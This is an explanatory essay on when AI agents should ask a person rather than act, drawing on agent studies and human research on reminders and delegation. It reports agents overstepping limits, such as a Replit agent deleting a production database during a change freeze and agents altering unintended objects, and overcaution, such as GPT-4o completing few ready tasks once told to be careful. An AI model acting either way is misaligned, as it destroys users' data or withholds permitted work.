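# When AI agents should ask a human rather than act alone

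## What is an agent deciding when it chooses to ask or to act?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in steps by using tools. It searches files, runs commands or sends messages, reads the results, and picks the next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as a loop that continues until the agent finishes or needs a person's input. People tend to hand over work in a sentence or two and leave the details open, so the agent repeatedly has to choose whether to go ahead on its own judgment or stop and ask. It faces this choice even when nothing in the task points it out. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when language models hand decisions back to people, counts every tool call and every committed change as a decision not to ask.

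### One instruction, three gaps

Suppose the manager of an online shop tells an agent to "clear out the old customer records" in the live database that the website runs on. The agent finds a table of 60,000 customers that shows when each one last ordered and which accounts are closed. It writes a script that would delete the 18,000 customers who haven't ordered anything for three years, along with their addresses and invoices. Whether it should run the script depends on what it is missing, which could be different kinds of things.

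The agent may not know what the manager means. "Old" could refer to customers who have stopped ordering, to closed accounts, or to rows left over from the shop's previous software, and "clear out" could mean delete or move to an archive. This is a gap in intent, and it calls for a clarification, a question about what the manager wants. But if the company's files include a policy that says when a customer record counts as old, the agent should read it rather than ask what "old" means. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule that an agent should ask only when no read-only check can settle the matter.

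They also prove that if two situations look identical in everything the agent may read, any agent, however capable, is equally likely in both to act before asking anything. For example, if two managers type the same request over the same tables, but one means closed accounts and the other means lapsed customers, better database skills won't help the agent tell them apart. Their tests used requests such as cancelling a reservation under a given name. The newest Claude and GPT models never went ahead when the search result included a count showing a second matching record, but they went ahead in 93 to 100% of runs when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another.

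Skill can hide a misunderstanding, because a capable agent can carry out the wrong reading of an instruction without any visible error. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine maintenance job, such as deleting a stale branch of code, and varied only the wording of the instructions. When the instruction named its object exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. When the wording was vaguest, with phrases like "the old one" that fitted several objects, they did so in only 8.6% of runs, and in 75.1% they changed something they should have left alone. The logs contained no sign of trouble with the tools, and the agents had simply picked a plausible object and acted on it. The agents had no confirmation step and did not use the strongest models, so these rates may not apply to better ones.

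Or the agent may know what the manager means and still lack permission. The manager may have expected to see a list first, or may have no authority to erase invoices that the accountants need. The agent's login allows deletion, but only in the sense that the software won't block it. In this case, the agent should request approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that such a request should name the specific action and its consequences. Here, the agent would say that the script will permanently delete 18,000 customers and their invoices, and ask whether to run it.

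An answer to a clarifying question does not by itself authorise an action. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which describes a permission check for customer-service agents, gives the example of a customer who has answered a question about the reason for a cancellation but has not yet authorised it. Similarly, a manager who replies that "old" means three years without an order has defined the word but not approved the action. An agent can just as easily make the reverse mistake of asking for approval when it needs clarification. If it is unsure what "old" means and asks "Shall I go ahead?", the manager may well say yes with other records in mind.

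Acting without permission has caused real damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents between people and agents, describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze on changes. A company founder who was using the agent reported that it had deleted the production database. The freeze left little to clarify, and the agent was able to run the commands, but it didn't have permission to.

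A person who asks for a deletion has often already given permission for it. Users can also give permission in advance. Anthropic's products, for example, let them mark each kind of action as always allowed, in need of approval, or blocked. Permission is missing only when neither the instruction nor a standing setting covers the step. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the operator's policy to determine when each tool needs approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and an attacker can manipulate it into treating a risky step as routine.

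Now suppose the manager has defined "old" and approved the deletion. The script may still be wrong. For example, two customers in one household might share an address row, so that deleting the lapsed customer also deletes the other's address. This gap is in the agent's ability. The agent can test the script on a copy of the database and, if it is still unsure, ask someone who knows the system. An agent with good reason to trust its script doesn't need to ask for this help, but it would still have needed the manager to define "old" and approve the deletion.

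Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian sort the reasons for pausing in nearly the same way, but they replace doubtful ability with facts the agent cannot confirm, such as whether an earlier step worked. They prescribe one limited check, then a handover to a person if doubt remains. In their scheme, an unmet requirement of the operation, such as a missing field or authorisation, triggers the pause regardless of how confident the model is.

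Confidence can be defined more broadly to include whether the agent has understood what the person wants. *Act or Escalate?* scores an agent's prediction against what the person would have wanted. By that measure, an agent that sees a 60% chance that the manager means the same thing by "old" as it does should be no more than about 60% confident in the deletion, however good the script is. Permission can't be treated as a matter of confidence in this way, because a 95% chance that the manager would say yes is only a prediction of an approval the manager has not given.

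### Judging, and acting on the judgment

To deal with any of these gaps, an agent has to notice it and then respond to it. Psychologists who study these two steps in people call them metacognition, which means judging one's own knowledge and abilities and using that judgment to decide what to do. The standard account, published by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens in 1990, calls the first step monitoring and the second control. The shop's agent is monitoring when it notices that its script handles shared addresses badly, and it is exercising control when it then holds the script back and asks for help. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) stresses that either step can fail without the other failing.

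Willingness to ask doesn't help an agent when its monitoring fails. *Negative emotion can be “more negative” for those with high metacognitive abilities*, an article on human problem-solving, notes that people who don't know they lack a piece of knowledge have little chance of looking for it. An agent that mistakes a faulty script for a sound one is likewise unlikely to ask about it.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, measured what an agent does after it notices that it cannot properly complete a task. They gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model 64 command-line tasks of this kind, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but in only 26 of those did it abandon the task in the required way, for the right reason and without inventing a result. The gap is large, but it is not a pure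 measure of control because some of the other 28 attempts may have failed on a formality.

*DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 scenarios about when to ask. Every model chose to ask less often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action. A model's opinion on when an agent should ask is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do when it has tools to act with.

Control can also operate as a fixed habit, without monitoring. Cacioli had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers across five sets of tasks, although on four of the five its scored answers were all correct. Five other models kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli considers this consistent with monitoring without control, but the behaviour alone doesn't show whether these models detected their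 errors and kept the answers anyway, or never detected them.

### What a confidence figure is good for

Monitoring produces confidence, which is the agent's stated or inferred probability that its answer or action will succeed. This estimate can be good in one respect and useless in another.

An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so about 70% of the cases it gives 70% confidence succeed. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, compare calibration to a weather forecaster whose predictions average a 60% chance of rain over a period in which it rains on 60% of days. Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to give higher confidence to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. It is often measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters (2025),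 in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

Imagine three agents that each write 100 database scripts, of which 75 work and 25 fail. A colleague has time to check 40 of each agent's scripts and starts with the ones that agent is least confident about.

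| Agent | Confidence it reports | Calibrated? | AUROC | Faulty scripts the colleague finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% for every script | Yes | 0.5 | about 10 of 25 |
| B | 95% for 60 scripts (57 work), 45% for 40 scripts (18 work) | Yes | 0.82 | 22 of 25 |
| C | 100% for the 75 that work, 99% for the 25 that fail | No | 1 | 25 of 25 |

Agent A gives a 75% chance of success every time and succeeds 75% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its estimates don't show which scripts to ask about, so the colleague might as well draw 40 at random. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a person who rightly believes that they got 75% of a memory test correct but is wrong about which items those were. Agent B succeeds as often as A and is just as well calibrated, but its low estimates lead the colleague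 to nearly all the failures.

Agent C follows an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). C's confidence figures separate good scripts from bad ones perfectly, but anyone who took them at face value would never check a script, because even the 99% that C gives bad scripts sounds safe. Someone with a record of C's past results could correct for this by learning that 99% means failure. Agent A's figures can't be corrected this way, because they don't distinguish good scripts from bad ones. Calibration matters most when an agent asks only if its confidence falls below a fixed level, called an ask threshold, because C would then act without asking at almost any setting.

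### Asking too little and asking too much

Under-deference means acting alone when asking would have had a better expected result, even allowing for the burden of asking. The shop's agent would under-defer if it guessed what "old" meant and ran the deletion. Over-deference means asking, or giving way to someone else's view, when acting on one's own judgment would have had a better expected result. The agent would over-defer if it asked the manager which table holds the customers when a harmless query would show it, or if it sought a second approval for a deletion the manager had just approved.

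Both definitions depend on the expected result rather than the actual one, so an agent that guesses which records to delete has under-deferred even if it happens to guess right. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that common tests of agents don't detect this. The database tasks in AgentBench, for instance, compare the final state of a table with the correct one, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a verified choice.

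Users complain about agents that act without asking and about agents that ask needlessly. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. They found 276 accounts of agents taking consequential steps without asking and 81 of agents asking unnecessary questions. These counts don't show which error is more common, because people are more likely to post about a deleted table than about an unnecessary question. Across all the kinds of failure in the study, a failure's rank on Reddit did not correlate with how many of 73 experienced users said they had encountered it.

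The same agent can act when it should stop and fail to act when it should proceed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested older models on 120 simulated tasks in which some input, confirmation or authorisation was missing, and on 24 matched tasks that supplied it. Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to stop in 46 of the 120 and failed to carry out 17 of the 24. A written instruction to be careful made GPT-4o stop in 100 of the 120, up from 64, but it then completed only 1 of the 24 matched tasks, down from 19. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models improved on both sets under the same instruction. More caution can therefore reduce one error while increasing the other, and to reduce both, an agent must distinguish tasks that lack something it needs from tasks that are ready to carry out.

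People make a similar choice when they decide whether to trust their memory or set a reminder. Setting a reminder is a form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. People choose largely by how good they think their memory is, and experiments can compare that belief with how much they actually remember. The parallel covers only the gap in ability, because people can't use a reminder to find out what a manager meant or whether the manager would agree.

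## Why do people use outside aids too much or too little?

Setting a reminder takes a little time and makes forgetting less likely, so whether it is worth doing depends on how good a person's memory is, which people have to estimate. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) proposes that people compare what they believe about their own ability with what they believe about the aid, and choose whichever they expect to work better. If that is right, people who underestimate their memory will set reminders they don't need, and people who overestimate it will set too few.

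### Low confidence and asking for help

*A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019) tested a choice close to the one an agent faces, because people could give up points for a hint. Participants learned lists of word pairs. Half of the pairs were easy because the two words were related, and half were difficult because they weren't. In most of the experiments, participants could save up to half of each list to the computer while learning it. In the test they saw one word of a pair and had to type the other, gaining 20 points if they were right and losing 20 if they were wrong. On half of the trials they could give up 3 points to ask the computer for help. It then showed them the first two letters of the missing word if they had saved the pair, and nothing if they hadn't.

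These payoffs determine when to ask. Suppose a person has a probability p of remembering the word, and a hint would raise that probability by h. Without the hint, they can expect 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20 points. With the hint, they can expect 40(p + h) − 20 − 3. The difference is 40h − 3, so asking raises the expected score whenever the hint adds more than 7.5 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer. This difference doesn't depend on p, so someone who has almost no chance of remembering a word still shouldn't ask if they know they never saved it. Confidence matters because it limits what a hint can add. A person who is rightly 98% sure of the word can gain at most 2 percentage points.

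Participants' choices roughly matched this calculation. In the first experiment, they saved 75% of the difficult pairs and 15% of the easy ones, and they asked for help more often on difficult pairs. Hu and colleagues compared several mathematical models of these choices. In the best one, people expected less from a hint when they were surer of their memory. Participants sometimes paid for hints on pairs they hadn't saved, probably because they had forgotten which pairs they had saved. In the last experiment, the computer saved every pair, so there was no doubt about which were saved, and less confident people still asked for hints more often.

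In three of the four experiments, participants also rated their confidence before they answered. Those with lower average confidence asked for help more often, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.84. Some of this is sensible, because people with worse memories have reason both to doubt themselves and to ask. But when Hu and colleagues controlled for how much each person remembered without help, the correlations were still between −0.43 and −0.66, so less confident people tended to ask more than others who remembered equally well.

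Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, found the same pattern with reminders, even when people had to think of the reminder themselves. Their 363 participants dragged ten numbered circles off the screen in order, and had to remember to take three of them to a different edge from the rest. In the first phase they had only their memory. In the second they could move the three special circles close to the correct edges in advance, to remind themselves where each one went. Boldt and Gilbert explained this trick to 188 participants and left the other 175 to discover it. After a correction for accidental moves, the first group set reminders for 53% of the special circles and the second for 39%. People may therefore underuse an aid simply because they don't think of it.

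In both groups, people who were less confident in the first phase set more reminders in the second, whatever their actual score. Participants were also too pessimistic overall. In the first phase, their confidence ratings averaged 75%, but they moved 83% of the special circles correctly.

Not every study finds this link. Richmond et al. (2024), in *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, report that people who underestimated their memory didn't offload more often when allowed to, either for remembering information or for remembering to do things later.

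Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, point out that the same number of reminders may be too few for someone with a poor memory and too many for someone with a good one, so a count alone can't show whether anyone set too many. They gave 138 people a memory task and two visual tasks, such as judging which of two grids had more filled squares. People with low confidence in the visual tasks set more reminders in the memory task, but they were no more likely to set more than they needed. Sachdeva and Gilbert traced this to real differences in ability that the confidence ratings reflected, which means that some people who doubt themselves and use many aids are right to do so.

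### When a reminder is worth its price

To tell whether someone used too many reminders, an experiment has to establish how many they should have used. *Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) did this by giving participants fewer points when they used reminders. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) used a shorter version of the task, which works as follows.

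A box on the screen holds six numbered circles, and the participant drags them to the bottom edge in order. Each time a circle leaves, a new one takes its place, until 15 have gone. Five of the new circles appear in blue, orange or pink, and after two seconds fade to the same yellow as the others. Each colour matches one side of the box, and the participant must drag the circle to that side when its number comes up. They can remember the colour while they drag the earlier circles, or immediately move the new circle next to the correct side as a reminder.

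Before each trial, the participant chooses between the two methods. Each special circle they handle correctly earns 10 points if they use memory, or between 2 and 9 points, depending on the trial, if they use reminders. On some trials the computer assigns the method regardless of their choice, so that the researchers can measure each person's accuracy with both methods.

A participant can expect 10 × (accuracy from memory) points per special circle from memory, and (points offered) × (accuracy with reminders) from reminders. The two are equal when the offer is:

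indifference value = 10 × accuracy from memory / accuracy with reminders

In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, untrained participants got 65% of the special circles right from memory and 97% with reminders. For someone with these scores, the indifference value is 10 × 0.65 / 0.97, or about 6.7. They should use reminders when the offer is 7 or more and rely on memory otherwise.

| Points offered per circle with reminders | Expected points with reminders | Expected points from memory | Better choice |
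|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.85 | 6.5 | Memory |
| 6 | 5.82 | 6.5 | Memory |
| 7 | 6.79 | 6.5 | Reminders |
| 8 | 7.76 | 6.5 | Reminders |

The researchers then use each person's choices to work out the offer at which that person actually switches from memory to reminders. The indifference value minus this switching point is the person's reminder bias. A positive bias means that they use reminders when memory would have earned more, and a negative bias means the reverse. The untrained participants had an average indifference value of 6.66 but switched at 5.06 on average, a bias of 1.60. At an offer of 6 points, a typical member of this group would take the reminders and give up about 0.7 points per circle.

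Gilbert and colleagues found that participants were biased towards using reminders even when they had a financial incentive to choose well. The bias was larger in some people than in others, and these differences were stable over time, so carelessness on a particular day doesn't fully explain it.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

Gilbert and colleagues also found that people who underestimated their memory had a larger bias towards reminders, as Risko and Gilbert's account predicts. But such a correlation can arise even if confidence has no influence on the choice. Ngai and Gilbert had planned to report this correlation, which was −0.275 in their untrained group. They then realised that it proved nothing, because both scores depend on the person's measured accuracy from memory. The confidence error is stated confidence minus this accuracy, and the reminder bias is calculated from an indifference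 value that depends on it.

A person might truly remember 65% of the circles, say so, and switch at the ideal offer of 6.7. If they are lucky on the trials that measure their memory, they may score 75%. They will then appear 10 points underconfident, and their ideal offer will be calculated as 7.7, which gives them a reminder bias of 1. If they are unlucky and score 55%, they will appear overconfident and biased against reminders. Among a few hundred people like this, apparent underconfidence and apparent reminder bias would be correlated, even though they all judged their memory correctly and chose perfectly. Luck often changes scores this much, because the measurement uses only 20 special circles, so two of them move the score by 10 points.

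Ngai and Gilbert replaced the correlation with a regression, which tests whether confidence helps predict where a person actually switches after allowing for where they ought to switch. Less confident people did use reminders at lower offers in the untrained group of the first experiment and in all four groups of the second. Confidence made no difference in the trained group of the first experiment.

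*Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (Boldt, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried another remedy with 600 participants. It measured memory on odd-numbered trials for one score and on even-numbered trials for the other, and still found a correlation of −0.2. This removes the shared luck, but real differences in memory still affect both scores. If everyone stated 60% confidence and switched at 5 points regardless of their ability, people with better memories would still appear both more underconfident and more biased towards reminders. Better evidence that confidence drives the choice has to come from experiments that change people's confidence and measure what they choose next.

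### Changing what people believe

In one such experiment, Gilbert and colleagues made the practice trials easy for some participants and hard for others, and worded the feedback positively or negatively. People with easy practice or positive feedback became more confident and set fewer reminders, although their memory was no better. In another experiment, Gilbert and colleagues told participants which method was likely to earn them more points, and the bias disappeared. With this advice, participants didn't have to judge their own memory or calculate which method would earn more, so the result doesn't show which of the two they had been getting wrong.

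Confidence didn't fully explain people's use of reminders, however. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020), the group given easy practice and positive feedback became overconfident but still used too many reminders, even though overrating their memory should have led them to use too few.

Raising or lowering everyone's confidence helps only the people who were wrong in the opposite direction. Training that shows each person their own error could help both overconfident and underconfident people. In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, all 164 participants did five practice trials from memory. Half of them also received training. Before each trial they predicted what percentage of the special circles they would get right, and afterwards they saw their prediction, their actual score and whether they had underestimated,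 overestimated or correctly estimated their memory. When all participants then estimated how they would do in the main task, the trained group's estimates were too low by 11 points on average and the untrained group's by 18. The average reminder bias was 0.81 in the trained group and 1.60 in the untrained group.

The second experiment, with 416 people, divided the training into parts. One group only practised, and each of the others received one more part than the group before it.

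| What the practice included | Average reminder bias | Average distance from own indifference value |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| Practice and predictions | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| Practice, predictions and actual scores | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| All of these and a statement of over- or underestimation | 1.13 | 1.99 |

Average reminder bias didn't fall as Ngai and Gilbert had predicted, and it was higher with the full training than with practice alone. However, the distance between where people switched and where they should have switched did fall, counting errors in either direction. This distance can fall without a drop in average bias because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. If one person switches 2 points too low and another 2 points too high, their average bias is zero, and it stays at zero if training corrects them both. The untrained group was also underconfident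 by only 5.5 points this time, instead of 18, so there was less shared error to correct.

This is weaker support than the first experiment gave. Ngai and Gilbert had preregistered the average bias as their main measure, but not the distance. The full training improved the distance only slightly, and the improvement only just passed a one-sided test. The training probably brings people somewhat closer to their own best strategy, but it doesn't reliably make them use fewer reminders. The useful part seems to be showing people their actual scores. Making predictions alone didn't reliably change which method people chose, and telling them in words that they had been over- or underconfident added nothing to showing them the numbers.

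Ngai and Gilbert also found a reason why people may not correct themselves without help. At the end of the second experiment, they asked participants to recall the confidence they had reported at the start. In all four groups, people remembered a figure closer to their actual performance than the one they had given, by an average of 5 to 9 points. Someone who misremembers their prediction this way will think they judged themselves better than they did. In the experiment, feedback came seconds after each prediction, but a person who decides not to set a reminder may find out only days later whether that was wise. Ngai and Gilbert suggest showing people their earlier confidence again when the result comes in.

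### When better beliefs don't change the choice

Engeler and Gilbert had tried similar training six years earlier, with 116 participants, and it improved their confidence judgments but did not reduce their overuse of reminders. Untrained participants underestimated their unaided memory by almost 15 points on average, while trained participants were off by less than 1. Yet the trained group still used reminders when memory would have earned them more, with a reminder bias of 1.64, against 1.16 in the untrained group.

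Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2020), in *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, also changed what people believed without changing what they did. They gave 159 students three memory tests. Regardless of the results, they told some students they had done better than about 79% of other students, told others they had done worse than about 79%, and gave a third group no feedback. The students then copied a pattern of coloured squares from one window to another, and could either memorise the pattern or rely on the display. The false feedback changed how they rated their memory but not how much they relied on the display. However, students given bad feedback reported relying on it more than those given good feedback did. People's reports of how much they use an aid are therefore poor evidence of how much they actually use it.

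Ngai and Gilbert suggest that people may not have believed the false feedback, but disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because the feedback changed the students' ratings of their own memory. The feedback may also have been of little use for the decision. A student who is told that they rank below their classmates still doesn't know how many coloured squares they can hold in mind, and can find out by copying a few. Grinschgl and colleagues propose that researchers consider such experiences during a task as well as people's general beliefs about their ability. The training in the reminder experiments, by contrast, used the same task that people then had to make choices about. Nobody has yet shown that it would carry over to a different task.

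### People who use too few reminders

On average, people in these experiments are biased towards too many reminders, but many err the other way. In the untrained group of Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment, the average bias was 0.79 and the average distance from the best strategy was 2.42, so about a third of the total deviation was towards too few reminders. Some of this deviation is measurement error, but Ngai and Gilbert also report wide differences between individuals, with some people highly overconfident.

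Boldt and colleagues linked this direction of error to a personality trait, a tendency towards compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts, which they measured with questionnaires. The trait occurs in obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders and addiction, and to a lesser degree in the general population. People with high scores had a lower reminder bias, although the researchers had expected them to set more reminders as extra checks. These people were also more overconfident, but that accounts for only about a fifth of the link. Boldt and colleagues suggest that some compulsive people may feel they ought to remember everything without help, but they didn't test this.

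Boldt and colleagues show that compulsive people set fewer reminders relative to their needs than others do. They conclude that these people risk having too little support for their memory, but the study doesn't show that they typically set too few reminders. The 600 participants as a whole had an average bias of 0.52 towards reminders, so a person with a lower bias than others may simply have been closer to the best strategy.

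### Misjudged ability or dislike of effort

If misjudged ability explains only part of the bias, the most likely other cause is that people don't like the effort of remembering. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (Gilbert, 2024) includes this effort in a model of how people choose. Anything a person holds in short-term memory takes up limited space that could be used for something else. Setting a reminder takes a small physical action, but there is practically no limit to how many a person can set. In the model, people weigh these drawbacks against the value of remembering. This helps to explain why participants in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores* (Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert) preferred to offload the most valuable intentions. Low confidence alone doesn't explain that preference, because a valuable intention isn't necessarily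 harder to remember than a trivial one.

People's choices between memory and reminders can't by themselves show whether they are avoiding effort or underestimating their memory. In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, the untrained group switched to reminders at an offer of about 5.1 points, where reminders earned about 1.6 points less per circle than memory did. Someone who judged their memory accurately but would give up 1.6 points per circle to avoid the effort of remembering would switch at the same offer. So would someone who didn't mind the effort but underestimated their memory. Before the main task, this group expected to remember 47% of the circles. If they had really remembered 47%, memory and reminders would have earned the same at an offer of about 4.9 points (10 × 0.47 / 0.97), which is close to where the group switched.

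The trained group expected to remember 59%, which by the same calculation implies an indifference value of about 6.1. The group switched at 6.3. In the second experiment, all four groups switched within about half a point of the value implied by their average confidence. On these figures, misjudged ability is enough to explain the average choice, leaving little for effort to explain. But matching averages don't show that each person's choices followed their confidence, and in the trained group of the first experiment, less confident people were no more inclined to use reminders than the rest.

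Engeler and Gilbert's trained participants, by contrast, judged their memory accurately but were still biased. Engeler and Gilbert paid everyone the same amount, whereas Ngai and Gilbert gave a bonus to the half of participants with the highest scores. Participants on a flat fee had little reason to work for extra points, and may have chosen reminders because these were easier. Engeler and Gilbert cite an earlier experiment in which paying people by the point reduced the bias but did not remove it. They also mention that some people may use reminders to make their results more predictable or to avoid looking stupid. However, their trials had twice as many special circles as Ngai and Gilbert's, and their training was different, so pay may not explain the different results. An experiment that varied both pay and training would help to settle this.

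If effort is part of the cause, some of what these studies call bias isn't a mistake. A person on a flat fee who gives up points to avoid the work of remembering loses nothing they care about. They may be choosing well under the definition of over-deference, which takes burdens such as effort into account. The same ambiguity arises with an agent that asks many questions. It may underestimate its chance of success, or it may judge that chance correctly but ask when it is confident enough to go ahead. Better calibration would correct only the underestimate.

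Almost all of these experiments also gave people a reliable aid. The hints were always correct, and participants with reminders got about 96% of the special circles right. Even so, Engeler and Gilbert's untrained participants underestimated how well they would do with reminders by about 6 points. When the aid is another person or an AI system, its ability is much harder to judge.

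## Does the same problem arise when people and machines hand work to each other?

People who can leave a decision to an AI system have to judge how well they would do by themselves, much as they do when choosing between memory and a reminder. An AI that can leave a decision to a person needs to make the same kind of judgment. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested delegation in both directions on one task in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, with 902 participants in their two main studies.

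### Dividing images between people and an AI

The task was to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. Participants chose one of ten categories for each photograph and earned 5 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier that gives each category a score that serves as an estimate of the probability that it is correct.

In the first study, 149 people classified every image themselves. Another 154 could click a button to leave an image to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers. To find out what would happen if the AI delegated instead, Fügener and colleagues had a further 146 people classify every image, then combined their answers with the AI's. The person's answer counted if the AI's highest score for an image was below 0.717, the average accuracy of the people working alone. Otherwise, the AI's answer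 counted.

| Who classified the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division between the two | 89.9% |

The last row counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right. When working with people, the AI came within 3 points of this limit, and only three of the 146 people lowered its accuracy below what it achieved alone. People who could delegate did worse than the AI alone and only slightly better than people who couldn't delegate, a difference that could have been due to chance.

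A person can improve on the AI's result only by classifying images that the AI would get wrong. The AI gave many of these low scores. Its scores were also well calibrated, averaging 0.769 on a set of images of which it classified 77% correctly. People were worse at choosing which images to hand over. Among the 59 images that at least 70% of people could classify, they delegated the harder ones more often. Among the other 41, how often they delegated an image was unrelated to its difficulty.

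Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations. People might misjudge their own ability, they might not know a good rule for delegating, or they might not want to use the AI. In the second study, 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. A second group was advised to delegate every image they rated below 4, and for a third group the software delegated those images automatically.

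| Group | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13% | 74.8% |
| Advice | 34% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation | 34% | 77.5% |

People largely followed the advice, so Fügener and colleagues concluded that distrust of algorithms wasn't the problem. Since a sensible rule hardly helped, they blamed poor self-assessment. People delegated in line with their own ratings, but their ratings of the hard images didn't reflect how hard each one was. Poor self-assessment may not fully explain the results, because some participants may have preferred to decide for themselves. When a low rating meant the image would go to the AI, people tended to give higher ratings, and the researchers suggest that some may have done so to avoid delegating.

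People's certainty partly predicted whether they were right. In the free-choice group, people were right on 43% of the images they kept and rated 1, and on 87% of those they kept and rated 4. But their certainty mostly reflected how easy the images were, and the AI could classify the easy ones too. Accuracy was 77.5% in the group with automatic delegation and 77.0% for the AI alone. These results can differ only on the images people kept, so people were less than one percentage point more accurate on those images than the AI would have been. Someone who knew exactly which images they would get right could have reached the best possible result by keeping only those. People had a rougher sense of their own ability, so they had little chance of finding the AI's mistakes, whereas the AI's own scores pointed to them directly.

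In a third study, 141 people saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image, but they delegated no more often and scored no better than people without feedback. In the reminder experiments, showing people their scores did bring them somewhat closer to their best strategy. The difference may be that people using reminders mainly need to know their average accuracy, while people dividing up images need to know which ones they will get wrong.

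### Whether the result applies to language models

Fügener and colleagues ran the first study in 2018 with an AI that only classified images and whose confidence scores predicted its errors well. An agent built on a language model may not have such scores. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar division of work with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using questions on specialist knowledge, long documents, fact-finding and the detection of deception. The model alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of untrained people answered 49.9% correctly. The best rule for sending low-confidence questions to people raised the result to 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

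People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 13% of the images in the image study, so there was less to gain from delegating. But the image classifier gained 10 of those 13 percentage points by delegating, while GPT-5-mini gained 0.4 of its possible 8.9. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Experts might have added more than untrained people did, and other models may be better at judging when they are wrong. The success of the 2018 image classifier shows what an AI can gain from people's answers when its confidence identifies its errors, but it doesn't show that AI systems in general delegate well.

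### Improving people's judgment of themselves

If people delegate poorly because they misjudge their own ability, then helping them judge it better should improve their delegation. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested this with 149 German estate agents. Each had to predict the listing prices of four apartments and could leave any of these predictions to an AI. Half first saw charts of how the AI's predictions depended on features such as living space. The charts contained no information about how good the estate agents were at predicting prices.

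Estate agents who hadn't seen the charts expected to get 54% of prices right to within 10%, but managed 11%. Those who had seen them expected 44% and managed 14%, so they were less overconfident, though still by a wide margin. They also delegated 54% of apartments, compared with 41% for the other group, and the average error in their combined predictions with the AI was about €184,000, compared with about €335,000. The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, so most of the estate agents would still have done better to delegate everything.

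A second experiment asked finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. The charts lowered confidence mainly among people who saw that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. Confidence fell by 6.5 points on loans that people usually judged wrongly and by 3.6 points on loans they usually judged correctly. People's confidence therefore became a little better at distinguishing their correct judgments from their wrong ones, but they also felt some needless doubt about the easier loans. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66%.

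Participants were randomly assigned to see the charts or not, so the charts probably caused these improvements. Among the estate agents, the charts also increased trust in the AI, which accounted for about 31% of the rise in delegation, while better calibration accounted for about 23%. Greater trust didn't explain why the estate agents became better at choosing which apartments to delegate.

The estate agents made the opposite mistake from most people in the reminder experiments, who underrated their memory and used reminders too much. *Enhancing AI Use*, a study of how information about an AI affects delegation, notes that people often delegate too rarely or delegate the wrong tasks. In both settings people acted on their beliefs about themselves, but whether people usually use too much help or too little depends on the task. The overuse of reminders is therefore no reason to expect an AI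 agent to ask too many questions.

### Why people who need help don't ask

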